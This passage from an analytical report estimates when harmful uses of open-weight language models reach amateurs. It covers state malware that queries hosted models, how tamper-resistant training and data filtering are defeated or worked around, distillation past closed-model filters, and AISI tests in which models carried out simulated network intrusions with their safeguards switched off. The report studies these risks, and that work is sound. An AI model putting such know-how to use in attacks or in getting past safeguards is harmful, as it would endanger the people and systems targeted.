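| WormGPT, 2023 | little sign that it helped beginners hack | GPT-J, according to its seller |
| Xanthorox, reported February 2026 | not as advertised | commercial models, including Gemini |
| APT28's malware, 2025 | yes, in real operations | Qwen2.5-Coder, open-weight |
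| Attack on a login check, May 2026 | yes, but perhaps never used at scale | unknown, probably not Gemini |
| Chinese state-affiliated groups, August 2026 | yes | DeepSeek |

APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, used a malicious program that got commands from a language model while running on victims' computers. Google described such malware in November 2025, and The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* names Qwen2.5-Coder, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as one of the models used. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese hacking groups more than doubled their attacks after handing routine work to AI. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also offers the models through an online service, so people can use them without running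 their own copy.

Both cases involve states, so they can't be used to date harm by amateurs. They are consistent with Lawfare's judgement that open-weight models help expert attackers work faster but can't yet run a whole campaign on request. That judgement predates the strongest open models of late 2026.

The clearest popular use of uncensored open models is sexual. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on them, many for erotic role-play, and some of the material involved children. One service, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. By contrast, the researchers found only 32 listings related to uncensored models across three criminal forums.

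Nobody has traced close to 1,000 victims a year to amateurs with open-weight language models, so there is no date for widespread harm. The lag between the LLaMA leak and widespread harm could still be shorter than the 3 years and 9 months that had passed by December 2026, because harm of this kind could be common without showing up in any count.

### Why private copies go uncounted

AI companies can read what criminals ask Claude or Gemini but not what they ask a downloaded model, so the companies' threat reports cover their own customers well but miss people who run models at home. APT28's malware was easier to trace than it would have been if it had used a private copy of a model, because it sent its requests to a model hosted on Hugging Face and carried the instructions in its own code.

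Evidence from victims rarely shows which model an attacker used. Google recognised the May 2026 attack code as AI-written from its textbook style, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score, but these features did not identify the model. A phishing email provides even less information, because it looks the same whether the sender used an open model, a closed model or help from a fluent speaker.

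Studies of public forum posts also miss some people, because anyone with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet and researchers can't see closed groups. Hughes and colleagues reply that if the tools were working well, somebody would be selling guides and add-ons, as happened with earlier criminal tools, and they found almost none for technical attacks. This is a good argument against a hidden boom among forum members up to mid-2026, but it is much weaker for people who never needed the forums because they got answers from the model.

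Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in September 2026 that people can assume all attackers now use AI in some way, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If he is right, counting cases that involve AI will soon be pointless. For a useful count, researchers would have to identify which attackers could not have succeeded without it.

### Open weights that resist retraining

Developers can't take back released weights, so researchers have tried to make models that are hard to retrain for harm. One approach simulates attacks during training. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained this way kept its safeguards through long fine-tuning. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random starting point, could defeat defences of this type. Developers can test only a few of the attacks that a defence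 must withstand after release.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out texts relevant to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had withstood.

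That is about 15 times as much text as Alpaca used, but training on it would cost only around $100. It takes 1.2×10^19 FLOP by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, or about a day on one A100 at $4 an hour, assuming the efficiency Meta achieved with LLaMA. An amateur could afford to go well beyond the tested limit, though finding enough relevant text might be harder than paying for the computing.

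Partial cuts to a model's biology training data don't seem to make it worse at biology, because plenty of text remains to learn from. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. Yet Wallace and colleagues found it about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut back in that way.

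O'Brien and colleagues found that even a thoroughly filtered model can use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the request or connects the model to a search engine. The user then has to find the right documents, which is some obstacle for a novice but not much of one for an expert.

Filtering is probably also less suited to hacking than to biology. A model can be useful to nearly everyone without detailed knowledge of pathogens, but breaking into software draws on the same programming skills that customers pay for. Filtering also can only be applied to future models, so anyone who wants an unfiltered one can keep using those already released.

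## Finding what holds a harmful use back besides computing cost

Amateurs could afford the computing for file sharing, password cracking and deepfakes a year or more before the harm became widespread. Nobody can yet say whether harm from open-weight language models has become widespread. The table compares the dates for the four cases. It splits deepfakes into three categories because they spread at very different speeds.

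| Case | Amateur affordability | Packaged tool | Widespread harm | Lag from affordability | Lag from packaged tool | What arrived last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File sharing | July 1994 | June 1999 | February 2000 | 5 years 7 months | 8 months | a searchable index |
| Password cracking | about 2007 | 1991 | June 2012 at the latest | about 5 years | about 21 years | large stolen lists |
| Deepfakes: face swaps | June 2014 | January 2018 | about March 2019 | 4 years 9 months | 1 year 2 months | a packaged tool |
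| Deepfakes: undressing | about November 2016 | June 2019 | July 2020 | 3 years 8 months | 1 year 1 month | a packaged tool |
| Deepfakes: AI-made child abuse images | August 2022 | autumn 2022 | September 2023 | 1 year 1 month | about 1 year | a good enough model |
| Open-weight language models | March 2023 | 2023 | no date | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Hardware doesn't explain why these lags differ. Face swapping ran on an ordinary desktop computer in 2014, while Stable Diffusion needed a gaming graphics card in 2022, yet the harm from Stable Diffusion came more than four times as fast. Nobody had written a convenient face-swapping program in 2014, whereas the people who wanted abuse images in 2022 already had forums and an audience and lacked only the model.

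Password crackers had both a program and fast graphics cards before they had a list worth cracking, and limited bandwidth held back film copying. Amateurs may still lack a motive to make political deepfakes, since an ordinary lie or a misleadingly cut clip is easier to make and often works as well.

Once the last ingredient arrived, harm became widespread within eight to 14 months in file sharing and deepfakes, and almost at once in password cracking. These cases are weak evidence for a general rule that widespread harm follows the last ingredient by about a year, because anyone looking back will pick whatever appeared just before the surge. An observer in 1997 could have named storage, modems or CD-copying software as the missing piece of file sharing and been partly right. The pattern is more useful for deciding what to watch than for predicting when harm will spread.

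### Which technologies offenders take up

The criminologist Ken Pease called the surge in crime that follows a new product a "crime harvest". A company designs something without thinking about crime, offenders find a use for it, and the company fixes the design afterwards. American mobile phone companies lost more than $800 million in 1995 to criminals who cloned customers' phones, then almost eliminated the fraud by changing their software. Other kinds of mobile phone fraud rose only modestly, so most of the crime did not move elsewhere.

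Paul Ekblom, another criminologist, describes the contest between offenders and designers as an arms race. In his framework, a crime happens only when several causes coincide: someone willing to commit it has the tools and knowledge, a vulnerable target is within reach, and nobody able to stop it is in the way. Cheap computing supplies only some of the tools, so the other causes must still be present.

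Violent groups are more selective than thieves about the technology they use. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin explains that two decades of jihadist attacks are a poor guide to what comes next, so she collected data from much further back. In her book *Power to the People*, which draws heavily on the examples of dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle, she concludes that such groups rarely choose the most advanced technology. They prefer things that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and already on general sale.

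By these standards, a hobby drone is an attractive weapon, unlike a laboratory-grown virus. A downloaded AI model is cheap and easy to hide, but whether it is simple to use depends on how much the user still has to know.

### A checklist of scarce ingredients

The checklist below applies to a new capability once amateurs can afford the computing.

| Ingredient | Question | Where it was scarce |
|---|---|---|
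| Material | Do amateurs have what the act needs to work on? | password cracking, before large leaks |
| Tool | Can a person do it without understanding how it works? | face swaps, before FakeApp |
| Remaining skill | What must the user still judge or do by hand? | criminal chatbots, whose code only experts could use |
| Physical means | Does it need equipment, supplies, transport or bandwidth? | film copying over telephone modems |
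| Motive | Who wants this, and is there an easier way to get it? | amateur political deepfakes |
| Reach | Can the offender find victims, or an audience? | file sharing, before Napster's index |
| Reward | Can the offender collect money or status and get away with it? | the organised MP3 scene, as its communal spirit faded |

Each ingredient should have a date and a piece of evidence, or a blank if there is none. A blank means only that nobody has looked or that those who looked found nothing, so it should not count as an obstacle.

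The estimate also depends on whether one person can supply the missing ingredient to everyone. A program, a set of model weights or a stolen list can spread worldwide overnight, but each new offender has to acquire manual skill, nerve and a place to work. If only a program is missing, the range of estimated dates should start very soon, even if the wait has already been long.

### The checklist applied to voice-clone fraud

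Suppose that 1,000 confirmed victims a year counts as widespread. The facts already dated for voice cloning fill in the checklist as follows.

| Ingredient | Evidence | Present by |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | a free program ran on one graphics card | June 2019 |
| Material | a few seconds of speech were enough | June 2018 |
| Tool | a web service let anyone clone a voice cheaply | January 2023 |
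| Remaining skill | the fake Biden recording took under 20 minutes | January 2024 |
| Physical means | a telephone | from the start |
| Motive | one call brought in about €220,000 | March 2019, probably |
| Reach | a call to one firm, later calls to many voters | March 2019, then January 2024 |
| Reward | the firm sent the money | March 2019 |

The web service was probably the last important thing amateurs needed. The New Hampshire recording shows that little skill was necessary by January 2024, but that was probably already true when the service opened. Adding the 8 to 14 months seen in file sharing and deepfakes to the service's opening date puts widespread harm between September 2023 and March 2024.

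Nobody can check that estimate without a reliable count of such fraud. The evidence in the motive row is also weaker than it looks, because the energy firm's case is unproven and fraudsters were already making money by phone using their own voices. If the old method pays just as well, voice cloning could be available to everyone and still add little to total fraud. Banks could help settle this by testing recorded scam calls for synthetic speech and comparing losses from those that use it with losses from those that don't.

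### Whether AI agents now supply the skill

The checklist treats skill as something an amateur either has or lacks. People disagree about how much AI has changed that, and the answer affects how far past delays can be used to predict how quickly a harmful use will spread.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who reviewed the 2024 election deepfakes, argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will change the economy slowly, because firms have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new ability makes much difference. Unlike some people, they explicitly don't extend this argument to crime in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt the technology.

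Kapoor and Narayanan rely on obstacles other than computing cost to limit misuse. A biological attack still requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, and governments can add checks on each. Their example from hacking is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so fuzzers became mainly a means of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition to stronger defences can be painful. In the early years of the web, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Schools, hospitals and power grids are now poorly defended against AI.

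The opposing argument is that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can supply the skill. Much of each past lag was spent waiting for a capable programmer to take an interest. For face swaps, 3 years 7 months of the 4-year-9-month lag passed before FakeApp existed. If an agent had written FakeApp in the week the method came out, the lag might have been 14 months. File sharing would not have sped up as much, because it also needed songs and users.

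#### Hacking

Hacking tests support the second view. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which was small and weakly defended. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Eight months later, two OpenAI models broke into a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they needed no human help and succeeded in every run they completed. The newer model succeeded 12 times out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI put that model's median cost at $168 a run, well within an amateur's budget.

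However, an amateur could not have got that result just by paying for it. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. The tests show that a model can supply the skill, but not that anyone can get that help, although downloadable models have been following the closed ones within months.

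Real attacks also suggest this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools that used to separate state hackers from individuals. In one case, suspected affiliates of an extortion group called ShinyHunters took login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But not all the attackers were beginners. One operator in the same cluster used ten rented servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords left in the code.

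Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is more systematic. It scored 832 banned accounts for how worrying their use of Claude was. Technical skill correlated only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. One would expect a correlation this weak if Claude were making up for missing skill. However, the score doesn't measure whether an attack worked, and only 54 of the accounts had used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, which is much of what makes an attack difficult.

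We can no longer safely assume that a lack of skill will hold amateurs back from purely digital crimes for years, but a lack of motive, reach or reward still can. The forum members whom Hughes and colleagues followed until mid-2026 had access to capable models but mostly used them for spam.

#### Laboratory biology

In biology, how much AI helps novices has depended on whether the test involves hands-on work. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Those with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had an expert score. The models alone often did better than novices using them.

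*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two studies from 2024 that found no significant benefit from AI, and a later trial that measured a 2.53-fold gain with Claude Opus 4. The gains on written tasks seem to have grown as the models improved, but the studies differ too much to establish a trend.

Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model the construction of a virus. About half could use the best AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

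AI did seem to help people get further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group completed the step. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but there were so few successes that the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

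The trial is weaker evidence than it appears that hands-on skill is the obstacle, because some participants failed after choosing plans that could not have worked. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to re-examine a planning step that needed no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone on to use a workable plan, partly because the models gave bad advice. Twelve people succeeded at the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so the success rate for the manual part was perhaps twice what it had seemed. The people who chose a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory, which would make 41% too high for everyone else. The 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes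 in that advice.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that laboratory inexperience is a weak defence. They think a beginner can learn basic techniques in weeks, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They worry that people lump these skills together and conclude that all are hard. This criticism is fair, but eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory were not enough for 94% of the trial's participants, half of whom came from biological subjects. A real amateur would also have to find a laboratory and supplies.

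Lone actors gain mostly information and troubleshooting help from AI, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), while organised groups can pool their skills to act on the same information. All five biological cases that Anthropic described in September 2026 involved working scientists, whom the company doesn't accuse of intending harm. These cases provide little evidence about novices, because Anthropic's filters are meant to keep such material from them. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly do some biological design work on their own.

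Kapoor and Narayanan's view therefore holds up better in biology than in hacking. An estimate for a biological capability can still treat physical steps and practice as barriers, but it should not assume that good advice is hard to get. The lab trial used models from mid-2025, and only a repeat with current models would show how much of its result still holds.

### How the estimate goes wrong

The four cases are in the table because people already knew or strongly suspected that harm had followed. The average of their lags therefore estimates how long harm takes when it occurs, and excludes cases where it never does.

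Several feared uses have stayed rare, some for decades. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have banned bomb-making information from the internet. The information spread anyway, yet the United States had far more terrorist bombings in the 1970s than in any decade since. Nobody is known to have set off a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Home gene-editing kits have been on sale since about 2016, with no known attack using them. Plans for a fully 3D-printed gun went online in May 2013, and although police now find more printed guns, they are still a small part of gun crime. Armed hobby drones are common in wars and among Mexican drug cartels but rare elsewhere, even though anyone can buy a hobby drone.

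Harmful uses appear to spread much more slowly when the estimate includes technologies that have not yet caused widespread harm. The lags for file sharing, password cracking and face swaps total 15.3 years, an average of 5.1. Adding the time elapsed so far for language models (3.8 years), printed guns (13.6) and home gene editing (about 10) brings the total to 42.7 years. Harm became widespread three times in that combined time, or about once every 14 years. This rough calculation assumes the same yearly chance of widespread harm for every technology, which is plainly false, and the added cases were hand-picked too. A sound estimate would need a list of everything people feared at the time, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

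Late detection has the opposite effect. Investigators date widespread harm by when they counted it, so the true lag may be shorter. If AI-made abuse images were already widespread when the Internet Watch Foundation first saw them in spring 2023, that lag was about eight months instead of 13. This error and the selection bias have different sources and unknown sizes, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

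A vague start date can distort the estimated lag more than both. The lag for password cracking was about five years or more than 15, depending on which hardware counts as powerful enough, and the lag for face swaps is halved if it is measured from a later, better system. An honest estimate includes both figures and an explanation of what would decide between them.

Copyright infringement is also a poor guide to mass violence. Millions of people wanted free music and saw little wrong in taking it, whereas very few want to kill strangers. Dynamite is a closer comparison. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867 and miners soon used it widely, but it became a regular political weapon only in the 1880s.

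For mass violence, the chance of a successful attack in a given year is a more useful estimate than the date when harm becomes widespread, because a single success may be a catastrophe. If, for illustration, 20 people a year attempted an attack and each had a 1% chance of succeeding, one attack would succeed every five years on average. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the interval would fall to about three and a half years. If AI also persuaded twice as many people to try, the interval would fall to under two years, but a laboratory trial would not detect the increase in attempts.

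## Estimating when an AI capability will reach amateurs

The lags for file sharing, password cracking and deepfakes all start on the date when amateurs could afford the computing power. When a capability exists only in a company's newest model, that date is still in the future, so forecasters have to estimate it before adding a lag.

How soon amateurs get a capability through published or leaked weights depends on how far open-weight developers trail the frontier and whether they choose to publish. If amateurs instead have to train a model from scratch, the timing depends on chip prices and better algorithms, which no single company controls.

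The estimate can change by years depending on whether amateurs download a model or train one themselves. Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 for anyone to download for free. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8×10^24 FLOP. At the efficiency and prices of Meta's LLaMA run, that much computing would cost about $48 million. At a middling rate of progress, an amateur with $3,000 would have to wait until about 2030 to repeat the training.

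### How far open models trail the frontier

Researchers usually measure the gap between closed and open-weight models by giving an open-weight model and several closed ones the same tests, finding the closed model that the open-weight one matches, and counting the months between their release dates.

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 (150) and GPT-5.5 (158). Scores for single models are much less certain than the average. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a margin of error from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the score of GPT-5.5, which came out three days later.

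The index covers general ability, so it is only a rough guide to hacking. AISI based its July 2026 estimate of four to seven months on 70 short hacking tasks. Of these, 18 need only a technical background and 8 need more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

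The lag was longer on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier of hacking even at release. AISI trusts this comparison less than the one on short tasks because it used fewer networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or because it fails to keep track of a long task.

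Later that month AISI and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview had done so three times in ten in April, and GPT-5.5 did so twice soon afterwards, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). If one success is enough, open models were about three months behind closed ones. But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and the two most reliable closed models completed the attack six and seven times out of ten.

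Kimi K3 was further behind at writing attack code. The two institutes tested this with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Models earn credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack, and the last stage is running any code the attacker likes on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, better than GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never reached the last stage. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

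The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may have done so much better on general tests than on this one because of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so a developer who collected Claude's answers would get few that show how to write an attack. This explanation is a guess about how Moonshot trained its model. If it is right, filters on closed models slow the release route as well as ordinary misuse.

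Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published the weights in November. The company said it had removed hacking material from the training data while keeping general programming, and that it did not want its open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). AISI still found that the model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks. The results below come from *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

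| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company with antivirus and other basic protections, attacked from inside | 3 of 10 runs, on average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 runs, on average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced: a better protected version, attacked from outside without a password | 1 of 10 runs | no full success, at best step 21 |
| Zero Energy: strong security and no planted way in | 0 of 12 runs | 0 of 12 runs |

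The lag was about four and a half months, or around five counting up to the release of the weights. With so few runs, one model could be noticeably better than the other without the results showing it. A model that succeeds in three of ten runs could have a true success rate anywhere between 7% and 65%. AISI didn't test exploit writing this time, so nobody knows whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind in that area, as Kimi K3 was on ExploitBench.

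### Why the measured lags differ

| Source | What the models had to do | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | many general benchmarks | 4 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| The same analysis | private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | get far into a 32-step attack | almost 7 months, for the better open model |
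| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | finish that attack at least once | about 3 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | write complete browser attacks | Kimi K3 had not caught up |
| AISI, December 2026 | attack three better protected networks | about 4.5 months |

The analysis of 17 benchmarks divides each benchmark's scores into steps, usually of five percentage points. For each step, it counts the months from the first closed model to reach that score to the first open one. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several steps on 12 September 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such comparisons, the lag was almost twice as long on tests whose questions are secret.

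The most likely reason for the difference is that developers train for the public tests, either on purpose or because the questions appear in text collected from the web. Some of the difference may instead come from how the models are hosted. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Still, attackers are not trying to solve public benchmarks, so the longer figure is probably more accurate for work that the developer has not specifically trained for.

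The trends conflict too. The gap on the 17 benchmarks was smallest around January 2025 and had grown since, while AISI found that it had narrowed since 2025. They may both be right, because AISI measured only hacking and tested only a few open models. A forecast that extends either trend relies on a small set of data.

General scores can also be badly misleading about a particular skill. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every run it completed, while Kimi never did. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a lag of only 93 days on another general index, but such figures are of little use for estimating when a hacking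 ability will reach amateurs.

Tests may also make open-weight models look further behind than they are, because a model's results depend on the software around it. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models as attackers, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. The firm then connected it to a harness, which is software that gives a model hacking tools and keeps it on task. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Sonnet 5 then rivalled Mythos, closing a 67-point gap without any change to the model. Booz Allen has not tested open-weight models with a harness tuned to them. AISI didn't tune its setup for them either, and thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do.

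However, these studies can also underestimate the lag, because they start from an open model and look back to the closed one it has matched. A forecaster needs to start from a closed model and estimate when an open one will match it. The studies' averages leave out any ability that open models have not yet matched, even if they have lagged for a long time. For example, browser attacks were still missing from Kimi K3's record in July, so they don't lengthen the estimates, although they are evidence that some lags are longer than the published ones.

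For a hacking ability, four to seven months is the best starting range, and ten months is a reasonable upper end for ordinary planning.

### From published weights to an amateur's computer

A model with published weights can still be too expensive for many people to run on their own hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, a heavy but common form of compression, they fill 1.5 terabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights would take 47 cards, which would cost roughly $100,000, not including the computers to put them in.

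Amateurs can rent access to a model instead of buying the hardware to run it. Faisal reports that AISI used Kimi K3.1 Pro through an online service and paid about $42 for each successful run. At prices like that, amateurs can afford even very large models almost as soon as the weights are released. The company hosting the model could notice an attack and close the account, but many companies can host the same open model, so an amateur banned by one could switch to another.

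For people who want a private copy at home, the better guide is Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that one top gaming card can run models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Epoch AI compared models small enough for one card with the best models of any size on four general measures. On one of them, a 31-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 53 in July 2025, nearly eight months after OpenAI's o1 scored 52. That version of Qwen3 has about a hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

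Epoch AI warns that small models are often tuned for particular benchmarks, so their real lag may be longer than those benchmarks suggest. For open models in general, the lag was about 1.8 times as long on secret tests. If the same is true of small models, their lag of six to twelve months becomes 11 to 22 months. A long attack is probably even harder for a small model, since one mistake can waste hours of work. Nobody has published an equivalent measurement of the lag in hacking ability for models that run on a single graphics card.

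### The retraining route

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, what happens as training becomes more efficient. In their model, efficiency improves because chips deliver more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. The two gains multiply, so if chips improve 1.4-fold in a year and algorithms threefold, a dollar goes 4.2 times as far.

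Falling training costs have two effects. The *access effect* is that more people can reach a given level of performance. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $24 million in a year and under $6 million in two. The *performance effect* is that everybody gets more for the same money. A company that spent $100 million again next year could train a model that would cost $420 million today.

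Because of the performance effect, the largest spenders usually discover a dangerous capability first. The access effect then brings it within reach of smaller companies and eventually individuals. In the meantime, governments and the largest spenders can prepare.

The wait is easy to calculate if the cost falls at a steady rate. Let *C* be today's training cost, *B* the amateur's budget and *r* the factor by which the cost falls each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*r*^*t*. Setting that equal to *B* and solving for *t* gives

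*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r*).

Going from $100 million to $10,000 is a 10,000-fold drop, and the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21. With *r* = 4.2, whose natural logarithm is 1.435, the wait is 9.21 / 1.435 = 6.4 years. The table shows the same calculation for faster progress in algorithms and for two other budgets, assuming throughout that chips improve 1.4-fold a year.

| Algorithms improve each year by | *r* | Years until $10 million is enough | Years until $10,000 is enough | Years until $3,000 is enough |
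|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| 6-fold | 8.4 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 60-fold | 84 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The $10 million column also matters for the release route. Many companies can afford to spend that much on training a model, though it is far beyond an amateur's budget, and any of those companies can publish its model's weights. By increasing the number of companies able to release a capability, the access effect can bring it to amateurs years before they could afford to train a model that has it.

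Errors in *C* have a limited effect on the estimates. If the model actually cost $1 billion, every wait grows by the number of years in the $10 million column, because that column also represents a tenfold fall in cost. Using Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49 instead of 1.4 for the chip rate shortens the longest wait for a $10,000 budget by only about three months. The rate for algorithms makes a difference of more than four years, and it is also the number people know least about.

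#### Three rates of algorithmic progress

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to predict text to a given accuracy halved about every eight months. The comparison left out most of what developers now do after the initial training, such as teaching a model to reason through a problem, so it probably understates recent progress.

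Ho and other researchers later put many benchmarks on a common scale and estimated a rate of about sixfold a year. Benchmarks measure whether a model can do a task, which is closer to what matters for misuse than how well it predicts text. But developers can raise a model's scores by training it for the test.

The 60-fold rate is the top of a range of 16 to 60 that Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in December 2025. Scher warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes. It looked for the models that had reached each level of ability with the least computation, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The method suits the retraining route because it tracks people catching up with an existing ability. This is easier than inventing the ability because they know it can be done and can often train on a stronger model's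 answers.

But the result depends heavily on which models are compared. In Epoch AI's figures, xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025 after about 5×10^26 FLOP of training. Less than seven months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with 1/86 as much training computation. xAI used far more computation than other developers needed for a similar score, so the 86-fold difference overstates how much algorithms improved. Epoch AI also calls its estimate of Grok 4's training computation speculative. Comparing only the most efficient models at each date avoids the worst of this error, but it favours models that scored well by chance or because their training closely matched the benchmarks.

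Image classification, a check from outside language models, gives a rate close to the slowest row of the table. The cost of training an ImageNet classifier fell about 3.8-fold a year between 2017 and 2021, counting improvements in both chips and algorithms. Sixfold a year is a sensible central rate for algorithms today, with threefold as the slow case and 60-fold as the fast case.

All three estimated waits may be too short for a real amateur. The formula covers the final training run but leaves out failed attempts, data and skilled staff. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. But better methods arrive in jumps, as they did for SHA-1 collisions, and one published shortcut could suddenly shorten the wait by a year.

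### The price of running a model

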